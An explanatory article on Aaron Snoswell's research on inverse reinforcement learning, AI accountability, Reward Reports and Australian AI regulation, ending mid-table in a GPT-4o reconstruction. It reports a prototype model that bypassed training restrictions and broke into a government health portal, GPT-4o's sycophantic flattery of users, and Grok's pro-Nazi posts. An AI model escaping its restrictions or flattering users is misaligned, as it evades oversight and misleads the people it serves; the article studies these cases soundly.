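# Aaron Snoswell on AI alignment as a question of accountability

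## Snoswell's technical background in inferring goals from behaviour

Aaron Snoswell is a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane who works on AI accountability. AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match what people want and expect of it. Much alignment research treats this as a technical problem of finding the right training method. Snoswell argues that it is also a social problem, because somebody decides whose values go into a system, and somebody should record that decision, oversee it and answer for the results. Accountability here means that those who build or run a system must explain their choices to others who can judge them and impose consequences.

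Snoswell's doctoral research was technical and dealt with inferring goals from behaviour. In theory, this looks like a direct route to alignment, because if a machine could work out what people want from records of what they do, nobody would have to write it down. Two papers he wrote with Surya Singh, of the surgical-robot maker Intuitive Surgical, and Nan Ye, of the University of Queensland, give a fairly precise idea of how much this approach can achieve.

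### From engineering to accountability

Snoswell started out in industry as a mechatronic engineer, a job that mixes mechanics, electronics and software. He worked on medical devices, robotics, and pilot and astronaut training. The University of Queensland awarded him a doctorate in 2022 for a thesis called "Modelling and explaining behaviour with Inverse Reinforcement Learning". According to his QUT staff page, *Dr Aaron Snoswell*, the thesis presents new theory and algorithms for the "maximum conditional entropy and multiple intent settings".

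An earlier biography, MINT's *Aaron Snoswell*, dates from his fellowship in computational law at the Australian Research Council's centre for automated decision-making and society (ADM+S). It already lists an interest in how "techno-legal mechanisms" could bring about both alignment and accountability. He is now a senior research fellow in AI accountability at QUT's Generative AI Lab. According to ADM+S's *Aaron Snoswell*, his projects there include measuring toxicity in large language models and studying how companion chatbots affect people's well-being.

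### Rewards, and the trouble with recovering them

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. At each step, the system is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state. A reward function scores each state or action, which defines what the system optimises for. For a route planner, the states might be road segments and the actions might be turns at intersections, with a penalty for each minute and dollar spent.

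Snoswell, Singh and Ye point out in a talk abstract, *Maximum Entropy Approaches for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that such a function is harder to write by hand than it looks. If the score omits tolls, a planner that optimises it will run up tolls without limit. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The researcher supplies recorded paths, known as demonstrations, and a description of how the world responds to actions. To keep the search manageable, the researcher usually also fixes a list of features, such as kilometres of highway or toll road, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm then has to find the weights.

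The problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not single out one answer. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any record of behaviour. An Oxford doctoral thesis, *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describes a second difficulty. To infer goals from behaviour, an algorithm needs a model of how goals produce behaviour, and in humans that relationship is too complicated for any simple model to capture in full. People hurry, forget and make mistakes, and an algorithm with the wrong model of mistakes will treat some of them as preferences.

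### The maximum entropy model

One popular way out is to pick the reward function that assumes as little as possible beyond the data. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced this maximum entropy approach to IRL in 2008, and Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to it to repair the derivation and the algorithm. The model assigns a probability to every possible path:

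p(path) = q(path) · exp(R(path)) / Z

Here p(path) is the probability that the demonstrator follows that path. R(path) is the total reward along it, optionally with later rewards discounted. The factor q(path) is the contribution of the world alone, which is the probability of the starting state times the probability of each transition given the action taken. Z is the sum of q · exp(R) over all feasible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If two paths have the same q and one has a total reward higher by 1, that path is e (about 2.7) times as probable, but the other is still possible.

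For worlds without chance, Ziebart's group had derived this formula rigorously. For worlds with chance they had relied on a heuristic argument. Snoswell and his co-authors replaced it with a short proof based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(path) · [log p(path) − log q(path)]

They look for the distribution p that is closest to q among those that reproduce the demonstrators' average features. If the recorded trips average 3 km of highway, the model's trips must too. The standard method for such problems is to attach a multiplier to each constraint and set the derivative to zero, which gives log p(path) = log q(path) + (multipliers × features) + a constant. Taking exponentials gives the formula above, with the multipliers as the reward weights. The same proof covers relative entropy IRL, a rival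 method that differs only in using a q that also includes some baseline way of behaving.

The algorithm fits the weights by adjusting them until the average features the model predicts match the demonstrators'. To predict those averages, it needs the probability of being in each state at each step. Listing all paths is impractical because their number grows exponentially with length, so Snoswell and colleagues use two running totals instead. A forward total adds up the weight of every partial path that arrives at a state, and a backward total does the same for every continuation from it. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by Z gives the exact probability.

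When demonstrations differ in length, the backward totals need a separate pass for each possible length, so the running time grows with the square of the longest path's length. The paper's padding trick adds a dummy state with no reward and no exit, where shorter demonstrations stay until all have the same length. One backward pass is then enough, and the running time grows only linearly. This made learning about 10 times faster on a small test grid and about 100 times faster on a larger one.

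The main comparison between the exact algorithm and earlier ones uses FrozenLake, a standard 4 × 4 grid on which the agent sometimes slips. It measures how much true reward an agent would lose by optimising the learned reward function instead of the real one. With 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm's average loss over 50 repeats was 55.2, against 634.0 and 596.7 for two published versions of Ziebart's algorithm.

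The gap is large, but "exact" here means that the algorithm matches the formula, which is not quite the same as matching the world. The paper's proof that the older algorithms are only approximate uses a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The older algorithms return equal visiting frequencies there, whatever the reward, while the formula requires more visits to the rewarding states. The older algorithms therefore get the formula wrong, but equal frequencies are what would actually happen, because an agent in that world has no control over anything. The formula multiplies the probability of the whole path, including the parts determined by chance, by exp(R), so it counts lucky outcomes as evidence of preference.

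The FrozenLake results fit this reading. The demonstrators played optimally but reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes, and the exact algorithm's error fell to zero only after the authors removed the failed runs from the data. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, avoids the problem by modelling each choice given only what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

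Snoswell, Singh and Ye also tested their algorithm on real drivers, using over 1.7 million GPS traces from 442 taxis in Porto, Portugal, recorded in 2013 and 2014. They matched the traces to a road map of 292,604 segments and discarded trips with missing data, loops, very short durations or excursions far from the city. Only 19,359 trips remained, about one in ninety, so the test covers unusually tidy driving. They trained on 70% of these trips and predicted routes for the rest, using the number of lanes, road type, speed limit and tolls as features.

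The exact model beat its competitors both on overlap with the route actually driven and on matching that route's features. Surprisingly, simply choosing the shortest path came second, far ahead of Ziebart's 2008 algorithm, which scored about the same as a model with random weights. The shortest path is therefore the most meaningful comparison for the exact model.

### Several goals in one dataset

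All of this assumes that the demonstrators share one reward function. Taxi drivers don't, because one passenger wants the cheapest route and the next wants the fastest. Multiple-intent IRL assumes that the behaviour comes from several groups with different aims, and infers a reward function for each. The trips aren't labelled by group, so the algorithm has to sort them and learn each group's reward function at the same time.

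The usual method, expectation maximisation, alternates between the two tasks. It uses provisional reward functions to estimate the probability that each trip belongs to each group, then refits the reward functions using those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the results change little. The final result depends heavily on the starting values. To improve the starting point, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) propose in *LiMIIRL* to cluster the trips by their features and use the clusters as the initial groups. Each group's first reward function can be either a maximum entropy fit or, more crudely, the average features of its trips.

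For the crude version they prove a guarantee. The next round of the algorithm will change the group memberships by at most ε per trip on average, where

ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) · 2(K − 1) / (β + K − 1)

K is the number of groups, δ is the share of trips that the clustering gets wrong, and β grows exponentially with the distance between the groups. With three groups, no clustering errors and β = 100, ε is about 0.04. With β = 1, ε is 1.33 out of a maximum of 2, which is close to no guarantee. The theorem is therefore useful only when the groups are separable. Even then, it guarantees only that the search starts near a resting point and does not bound the distance between the learned rewards and the true ones.

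The authors tested the idea first on an artificial grid, ElementWorld, where they knew the truth. An agent crosses from bottom to top through lanes of different materials, and each of three groups prefers one material, paying 1 point per step on it and 10 on the others. Each of the 100 repeats used 100 demonstrations. They then turned to the Porto taxis, with eight rounds of training on 1,000 trips and testing on 8,000, and estimated from the data that there were about three groups. Lower numbers are better throughout:

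| Starting point | Grid: rounds needed | Grid: misfit to new data | Grid: grouping error | Grid: reward error | Taxis: rounds needed | Taxis: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 | 1.2 | 68 |
| Clusters, average features | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 | 4.2 | 243 |
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 | 3.3 | 198 |
| Correct groups supplied | n/a | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 | n/a | n/a |

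On the grid, clustering first brought the results level with those of an algorithm that already had the correct groups. The improvement in grouping is solid (about three quarters, although the paper's text gives 90%), but the uncertainty ranges for the reward error overlap slightly. The misfit results are worrying because misfit is the only one of these measures a researcher has on real data. A random start explains new data almost as well as a good one, but gets the groups and the rewards badly wrong.

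On the taxi data, the version with the guarantee was no faster than a random start, while the version without one was about three times as fast. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to the data, which "substantially violated" the separation assumption. They found that 85 to 90% of the drivers shared a preference for higher speed limits, and that the rest differed by district and type of road. Their listed features are road type, lanes and district, so road type presumably stands in for speed. The groups look sensible, but they can't be scored because nobody knows the drivers' real aims.

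In an appendix on social effects, the authors concede that separating individual preferences in unlabelled data carries a slightly higher risk of surveillance than earlier IRL did. They argue that consent mitigates this risk, because IRL typically needs a record of actions as well as positions, and collecting one usually requires the subject's agreement. The taxi data make this a weak defence, because the sequence of road segments determines every turn, so anyone who holds a GPS trace has the actions too.

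### Sixty cheap trips and forty fast ones

An invented example, found in neither paper, shows what remains open even when the inference works. Suppose that 100 taxi trips run between the same two points, that 60 take the cheap route and 40 the fast one, and that chance plays no part. Under the maximum entropy model with one shared reward function, the ratio of cheap to fast trips is exp(gap), where the gap is the difference in total reward between the two routes. The best fit is a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the cheap route, so under this model everyone has the same mild preference for it.

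Now suppose there are two groups with strong, opposite preferences. One, with a weight of 0.6, prefers the cheap route by a gap of 5, and the other, with a weight of 0.4, prefers the fast route by the same gap. Each group takes its preferred route 99.3% of the time, so the expected number of cheap trips is 100 × (0.6 × 0.9933 + 0.4 × 0.0067), or 59.9. This is too close to 60 for this single choice to distinguish a nearly indifferent population from one divided between two strong, opposite preferences.

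Repeated trips by the same driver can distinguish separate camps of drivers from a mild preference that all drivers share. If each driver belongs to one camp and makes the trip twice, the two trips match about 99% of the time, compared with 52% under the shared mild preference. LiMIIRL has no record of who drove, so it has to rely on many different trips and features instead.

Even if the data show that there are two camps, a company that wants to automate the taxis still has to choose a reward function. Maximising the shared one sends every passenger by the cheap route, because it favours that route, if only by 0.41. Keeping both means that somebody must decide which applies to whom. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are only a count of past trips, so they don't settle whether the larger camp should prevail or whether people living along the fast route should have a say. Snoswell later wanted developers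 to record decisions of this kind in documents that he and others call Reward Reports.

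## Snoswell's case that alignment is not only a technical problem

In *What is ‘AI alignment’?*, Snoswell (2023) called alignment a "limited and inadequate" way to think about safety. He wrote the essay alone, the year after he received his doctorate, for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. OpenAI had recently announced a research plan it called "superalignment", and governments in Europe, Britain and Australia were working out what to do about AI.

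The essay divides alignment research into two schools. In top-down alignment, designers state the values a system should follow, as the novelist Isaac Asimov did with his three laws of robotics. In bottom-up alignment, they try to infer human values from data and then build systems that fit them. IRL, the subject of Snoswell's thesis, is a bottom-up approach. The essay never mentions the thesis, but it lists a closely related method, Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, among proposals with "esoteric names".

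Both schools have the same problem. Somebody has to define human values, choose which ones matter and decide what happens when people disagree. A top-down designer does this at the start by writing the rules, while a bottom-up designer does it less visibly by choosing whose behaviour to record and how to combine the records, as with the sixty cheap taxi trips and the forty fast ones.

OpenAI's superalignment plan was supposed to get around this by building an AI system roughly as capable as a human researcher and having it help align much more capable ones. Snoswell replies that OpenAI would first have to align the helper. This objection doesn't rule out the plan, since a weaker system may be easier to check, but the people who align the helper still have to settle the question of values.

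### Three objections

Snoswell begins with the goal of alignment, which he thinks nobody has defined well. Researchers aim for goals such as "provably beneficial" systems or the prevention of human extinction, and he argues that a superintelligent system could meet such goals and still do immense harm. The argument is strongest against the extinction goal, since a system could keep all eight billion people alive while spying on every one of them. It is weaker against "beneficial", because a system that does immense harm would count as beneficial only if somebody had defined the word wrongly. The argument also fits poorly with Snoswell's own definition of alignment, which is about matching what "we" want and expect, because hardly anyone wants to be spied on. It still supports a narrower point, which is that his definition depends heavily on who "we" refers to, and no training method determines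 that.

He next objects that AI is social as well as technical, so safety also depends on things that changing a model can't fix. He lists exploitative labour, misappropriated data, ecological damage and the political economy of AI development, meaning who owns the systems and who profits. He also wants more honesty about AI's likely uses, such as authoritarian surveillance, and about who will benefit. He expects the established technology companies to do so.

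Surveillance is the strongest example. If a government orders a system to track dissidents and the system does so without mistakes, its behaviour matches what its operator wants and expects, and better alignment techniques would only make it more useful for tracking them. Labour is another good example because alignment methods themselves depend on it. Developers often adjust chatbots using ratings from human reviewers. In an August 2026 article included in ADM+S's list of its researchers' commentary, Fan Yang described data labelling as temporary work that often falls to marginalised workers in exploitative conditions.

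Snoswell's third objection is about power. "Technologists shouldn't be the ones deciding what risks and which values count," he writes. He thinks public debate and democratic institutions should set the rules. He credits OpenAI with consulting people from different fields of work while designing ChatGPT, but warns against trying to "solve" safety by gathering feedback from a broader group without making room for bigger questions.

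Suppose a company asked 100,000 people which of two answers from its chatbot they prefer. It would get a better picture of public taste than by asking its own staff. But however many people it asked, the company would still have written the question, chosen the respondents and kept the right to ignore the result. Nobody would have had a chance to say whether the chatbot belongs in schools, or whether the company should have used other people's writing to train it.

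Snoswell adds that alignment researchers are too alike. Many have ties to effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, and to rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning. He says women and marginalised groups are underrepresented, although they have historically driven progress in understanding the harm technology does. The essay includes no figures for these claims.

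The essay's larger gap is that Snoswell names no institution or procedure through which the public would decide. He also doesn't say what should happen if the public chooses badly or can't agree. Reward Reports are more specific about how developers could open their decisions to outsiders.

Snoswell concedes that alignment research may turn out to be useful, but he objects to the framing, which casts AI companies as guardians protecting users from rogue AI even though they build the systems that may do the harm. He would start instead by acknowledging and addressing existing harms such as bias, misuse and labour exploitation.

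### How values got into Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted pro-Nazi remarks. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, Snoswell used the episode to explain four points in the making of a chatbot where developers put values in.

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers filter out what they don't want and give extra weight to what they do. OpenAI considered Wikipedia higher quality than its other sources, so it used Wikipedia up to six times as often in training GPT-3. Grok's training data include posts from X, which Snoswell thinks might explain reports that the chatbot checked Musk's opinion on controversial topics. Musk had also asked X users to send in facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Snoswell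 says that outsiders don't know whether xAI used them.

The next stage is fine-tuning, in which human reviewers or other AI systems grade the model's answers against a manual of preferred positions. *Business Insider* found that xAI had told its reviewers to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In the same documents, xAI told them that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and that it shouldn't claim both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. An engineer can't apply the last rule without deciding which debates have two reasonable sides.

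The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Grok's included instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". Snoswell judges that these two instructions were "likely key factors" in the Nazi remarks, but this is an informed guess because he did not run the model with and without them.

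Finally, developers can add guardrails, which are filters that block certain requests or answers. OpenAI says it doesn't permit ChatGPT to produce hateful or violent content, and the Chinese model DeepSeek censors discussion of Tiananmen Square. Snoswell's informal testing suggested that Grok had looser filters than its competitors.

Snoswell concludes that every major AI system reflects its maker's worldview, and that the main question is whether companies will be open about whose values they encode and why. By that standard, he finds Musk both more honest than his competitors, because Musk's influence is easy to see, and more deceptive, because Musk claims objectivity. When another company's chatbot goes wrong, outsiders have to guess whether the cause was the leadership's views, caution, pressure from regulators or an accident.

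Snoswell's examples also show how little outsiders could see, even at a company that says as much publicly as xAI. The public learned about the training data from Musk's remarks, about the reviewers' manual from a journalist's investigation, and about the filters from whatever testers could work out. xAI published only the system prompts, and Snoswell gives it credit for that.

But xAI published its chatbot's instructions and the harm still occurred, which is a problem for an argument that ends with disclosure. Publication let Snoswell point to a likely cause, which he could not have done for most chatbots. It didn't give anyone outside the company the power to block the instructions, which xAI was changing daily at the time. Publishing an instruction doesn't explain why the company chose it or impose the consequences that accountability also requires.

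The consequences in this case were mixed. xAI apologised and said it had acted to ban hate speech from Grok's posts, but that was its own decision. CBS News republished the article alongside a link to a report that the Pentagon would start using Grok under a $200 million contract with xAI. The only outside penalty Snoswell mentions is a ban in Turkey for insulting politicians. So it matters a good deal who holds the power to punish, but Snoswell does not discuss this in the article.

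### Starting with existing harms

Snoswell's research on misogyny illustrates what he means by starting with existing harms. His QUT profile describes work on "socio-technical interventions" to reduce toxicity in large AI models, particularly sexism. Developers commonly check for such harm with a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how rude or hateful a text is. In *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023), Snoswell, the first author, and his colleagues tested whether such a classifier can detect misogyny in text written by a language model.

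They needed two models that differed in misogyny but were otherwise as similar as possible. They took posts from two Reddit communities of men who describe themselves as unable to find a partner: r/Incels, known for its hostility to women, and the milder r/ForeverAlone. They fine-tuned one language model on each community's posts and had both models generate text. They then scored the output with an open-source toxicity classifier and a list of misogynistic terms that feminist researchers had compiled.

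The classifier could not meaningfully distinguish the two models, but the word list detected the difference the researchers already knew about.

Suppose that 30 out of every 100 posts from each of two models get a high toxicity score. In one model's output, most of the 30 are men insulting themselves, and in the other's, most are insults aimed at women. A developer who judges safety only by the score will conclude that the models are equally safe, and by choosing that measure has already made a decision about whose harm counts. If the developer then trains the models to lower the score, the insults to women won't necessarily be reduced first.

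The paper rightly calls its results preliminary. A word list misses contempt expressed in ordinary words, and it counts posts that quote a slur in order to object to it. The team also chose two communities they knew to be different, so detecting that difference is close to the minimum a useful measure should do. The paper dates its data to 2011–2016 in the main text but to 2011–2019 in the appendix.

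Still, this is probably the best evidence for Snoswell's view in his own research. An engineer working alone would most likely have used the standard classifier and seen nothing wrong, and people who study misogyny had to supply a measure that worked. However, the remedy is a better measure, which developers could add to their tests right away. The study therefore supports the claim that alignment is not *only* technical, but does not suggest that technical work is irrelevant.

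Snoswell seems to agree, judging by the work he supervises. He is the principal supervisor of a QUT doctorate called "Compassionate AI: A Care Ethics Approach to Value Alignment in Generative AI". Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships and the needs of people who depend on others, whereas most rival theories start from general rules or from adding up benefits. Judging by its title, the project treats value alignment as a goal worth pursuing but bases it on a different ethics. The project is the student's, so it is some evidence of Snoswell's interests but not a statement of his position.

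### Australia's guardrails

Australia is a good place to see how democratic institutions go about setting rules for AI. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They included human oversight and ways to challenge an AI system's decisions, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). The government offered three options for making the guardrails law: adding them to existing laws, passing a framework law and amending existing laws to match, or passing a new AI Act for the whole economy. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* reports over 300 submissions to the consultation.

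The Analysis & Policy Observatory, an online library of policy documents, lists two of these submissions under Snoswell's name. However, neither submission's entry there names him as an author, so his contribution to them is unclear.

The first came from ADM+S. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) argued that most Australian law provides a remedy after a breach but does not explicitly require organisations to act in advance. They wanted an AI Act that would impose the guardrails across the economy immediately, perhaps with exceptions for heavily regulated sectors and with stricter rules for government. They proposed that ministers be able to update the details as the technology changes, through binding instruments that parliament can strike down. A central AI body, possibly temporary, would impose the guardrails on government agencies and keep the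 whole system current. They called the guardrails an important step but not a complete answer.

In the second submission, *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues from QUT instead recommended a framework approach, with amendments to existing laws in the near term. They also doubted that prevention and mandatory standards could deal fully with bias, surveillance or a lack of accountability. Both submissions supported mandatory guardrails, so it's fair to associate Snoswell with that position, but they don't show that he personally wants an AI Act.

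The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 then dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws, with help from a new AI Safety Institute. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the institute is to test AI systems, share information and advise, while existing regulators remain responsible for dealing with harms. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal". Goldenfein and Parker had signed the ADM+S submission, and Weatherall had sat on the expert group that helped the government draft the original proposal. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) reported in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that the government also scrapped its plan for a permanent advisory body of AI experts.

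This is awkward for Snoswell's third objection, because an elected government published a proposal, invited comments, received hundreds and decided against binding rules. Anyone who says democratic institutions should choose has to either accept that result or explain what was wrong with the process. One possible flaw is that the public had too little information to judge, and the government's own record gives some support for this. When ADM+S researchers examined 224 government agencies in 2025, they found easily identifiable statements about AI use at only 29, although a deeper search found 101 links.

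In July 2026 the government moved back towards regulation. It set up an Office of AI and promised national standards, which it expected to put into law in early 2027. Most of the detail in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* concerns data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use as little water as possible. It also promises that writers, artists and journalists will keep control over the use of their work in AI training. In 2023 Snoswell had listed ecology and misappropriated data among the things that a purely technical view of safety leaves out.

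A security breach by an AI model finally led to binding safety rules in Australia. In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into a government health statistics portal, where it reached a section holding private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

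On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and a law covering all frontier AI companies, those that build the most advanced models, that operate in Australia. They will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents rapidly, or face significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Two of these were to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour and to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

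The incident supports Snoswell's argument that alignment is not only a technical problem, but it weakens the contrast he drew in 2023 between real, present harms and alignment research, which he said tended to focus on hypothetical future systems. OpenAI kept quiet for three months. A better training method would not have fixed that, though a duty to report, enforced by a regulator, might have. But the incident also involved an existing model that ignored its restrictions and broke into a government website. Rogue AI is now an existing harm, and it took a case of it to get the binding rules that the government had turned down a year earlier.

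Snoswell does not appear to have commented on any of this. ADM+S lists its researchers' articles in The Conversation up to September 2026, and his most recent is a piece on AI detection tools that he co-wrote in November 2025.

The new rules are also narrower than the guardrails that the two submissions supported. Those guardrails would have covered high-risk uses of AI across the economy, including in hospitals and government agencies, while the new duties apply to the companies that build frontier models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety and security frameworks among the duties. None of the announced duties would require a company to say whose values it has built into a model, or why.

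## Reward Reports as a tool of accountability

A Reward Report is a regularly updated document in which a developer records what a deployed system optimises for, why its designers chose that goal, whom it affects and what has changed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the format. Thomas Krendl Gilbert is the paper's lead author, and Snoswell is listed last, after Nathan Lambert, Sarah Dean and Tom Zick.

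Snoswell's four co-authors, including Gilbert and Dean, had already introduced the idea in February 2022 in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a paper for policymakers that covers law and enforcement. Snoswell's co-authorship of the later paper, which the group revised in 2023, suggests that he supports the format and the reasoning behind it, but not necessarily the earlier legal proposals.

### Why a new model card for each version is not enough

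AI developers already had two standard kinds of document. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain where it came from and what it is for. In a model card, developers describe a trained model, including its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. Both describe something fixed, but a deployed system keeps changing because its developer retrains it on users' behavior, which the system itself influences.

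Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why issuing a new model card with each version would not be enough. An update can undo earlier work to limit harm. Model cards also leave out why the designers chose a particular learning algorithm, what they expected of it and what evidence would change their minds. Finally, many people use a model through an interface that looks the same whichever version is running.

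A company could fix the first and last of these by numbering its versions and listing the changes. The missing reasons are a more serious problem. If designers write down what they expect an update to do, readers can later check whether it did.

To show what designers should track, the paper distinguishes three kinds of feedback, using a chatbot as the example. Control feedback selects the next action based on the current situation. In a chatbot, the language model does this by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the conversation so far. The replies change as the conversation develops, but the rule that produces them stays the same.

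Behaviour feedback changes the rule the chatbot follows. The developer collects data on the chatbot's performance, such as users' votes on its answers, and uses them to retrain the model.

Exogenous feedback is change that a deployed system causes in the wider world but that its specification does not cover. Chatbots, for instance, have changed web search and the way people in many fields write. Engineers often notice only that new data no longer look like the training data. Gilbert and colleagues want them to record the cause as well, since it may be their own system.

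Designers could in principle include such effects in the specification by measuring more of the world and planning further ahead, but Gilbert and colleagues think some will always be left out in practice. This is why they write that reward design "amounts to a political decision" for many systems. Whoever writes the reward function chooses which effects to leave out, and other people have to live with them.

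"Political" may seem a big word for a line of code, but a traffic example in the paper's appendix bears it out. In this hypothetical deployment, a central controller advises self-driving cars near a Californian freeway exit, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. At each moment it earns the reward

r = v_des − |v_des − v| − α · Σ max(h_max − h_i, 0)

Here v_des is the target speed of 25 metres per second, v is the actual speed of the traffic, and h_i is the gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle in front. The designers set the minimum gap, h_max, at 1 second and the weight α at 0.1. A car that follows 0.4 seconds behind the vehicle in front therefore loses 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06 points, the same penalty as for traffic moving 0.06 metres per second below the target. By choosing 0.1, an engineer has decided how much speed a safe gap is worth. The formula has no term for the people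 who live on the streets around the exit.

### The six parts of a report

A report opens with system details, which cover who runs the system, how long the reward function will be in force and whom to contact. Under optimisation intent, the designers state the goal in plain words and explain why a learning system suits it better than a simpler one. They also list the measures used to calculate the reward and any known ways such systems go wrong. The institutional interface covers whose role the system takes over, who else has a stake in it and how they can object.

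The implementation part, the most technical, covers how the designers built the reward, how they weighted its components, where the data come from and which effects they left out of the model. The evaluation part covers their tests and how well these predict behaviour in real use. The last part, system maintenance, sets out when and why they will revise the report.

Four fields matter most for accountability. One of them, *oversight metrics*, lists measures that the designers watch but do not reward, and explains why they left them out. Once a system optimises a measure, it stops being an independent check, because the score can rise without any real improvement. In the traffic example, one oversight metric is the longest time any vehicle spends on the controlled stretch, since average speed could look excellent while a few drivers were stuck.

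Under *recourse*, designers say whether users and other affected people can contest the system's decisions, and how. *Update triggers* are events that require a revision ahead of schedule. The paper's examples include a safety measure that crosses a set threshold and a group of stakeholders "empowered to demand a system audit". The second would move some power outside the company, but a contract or law has to create that power because a report can only record it.

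Gilbert and colleagues call the *changelog* the key difference between their format and others. It dates each change and explains it in light of earlier reports. In the traffic example, the system earned less reward on the road than in simulation, which led to a technical review. The designers found that their simulated 500-metre stretch of road was too short for traffic waves to form. They consulted the state transport department and lengthened it to 800 metres. This is a good model for an entry, but nobody had to admit a real mistake because the deployment is imaginary.

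### What the BlenderBot 3 report leaves open

The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through user feedback. Gilbert's group and a collaborator, Soham Mehta, compiled its Reward Report from Meta's published material, with help from the company's team.

The report's evaluation section shows why user votes may be an unreliable measure of the chatbot's quality. Users of the largest version marked only 1.15% of its answers as off-topic and reacted positively to about 4%. The report suggests that people vote only on unusually good or bad answers, in which case the chatbot may be much worse than the votes indicate. Meta's paid testers do not fully replace these votes, because their conversations ran to only 15 messages. With the smaller version, they also tended to call an answer off-topic where ordinary users were more likely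 to call it rude.

Other fields contain little detail. Users had no direct recourse beyond downvoting an answer and commenting on it. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model, and its team had not specified what would trigger a new report. The fields for measurement details and engineering tricks are blank. The changelog contains advice on how to keep a changelog, a note that nobody had updated the chatbot as of January 2023, and a longer paragraph about a separate Meta project.

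The worst gap is in the environment field, where designers should state which outside effects they have left out. The field is meant for exogenous feedback, the paper's most distinctive concept, but the entry includes none. It records only that people use the chatbot online, on personal computers, and that it apparently has no interface for building it into other products.

The main text lists four questions that the report raises: which measures Meta uses, how often it will retrain the model, what output would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. The appendix answers only the first. Publishing the unanswered questions still has some value, because a journalist or regulator would know what to ask. Another question was how Meta would weigh users' feedback against the labels it had paid for during the initial training. About two years later, a similar question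 of weighting was central to a failure at OpenAI.

### A Reward Report for GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the reward. The company trains its models by RL on several reward signals, each with its own weight. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

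Some invented numbers show how a shift in weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' votes gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the votes 0.2, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. A report that listed the signals without their weights would not show the change, because the signals themselves stay the same.

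The table below is a reconstruction, written by neither OpenAI nor Gilbert's group. The entries in the template's main fields are drawn from OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company's later account.

| Field | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A more intuitive and effective default personality | Over what period users should benefit |
| Performance metrics | Correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published guidelines and user approval, now including votes | The weights before and after |
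| Oversight metrics | Offline tests, a small trial with users and experts' impressions, but no launch test for sycophancy | Which result would have stopped the launch |
| Known failure modes | Sycophancy, which staff had discussed "for a while" | How the new signal would avoid it |
| Outside effects | More people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice | Whether anyone was tracking this before launch |
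| Recourse | Votes on answers and custom instructions | Whether users could contest the update itself |
| Changelog | Five major updates in about a year, with release notes that OpenAI admits said too little | The reason for each update and its expected effect |

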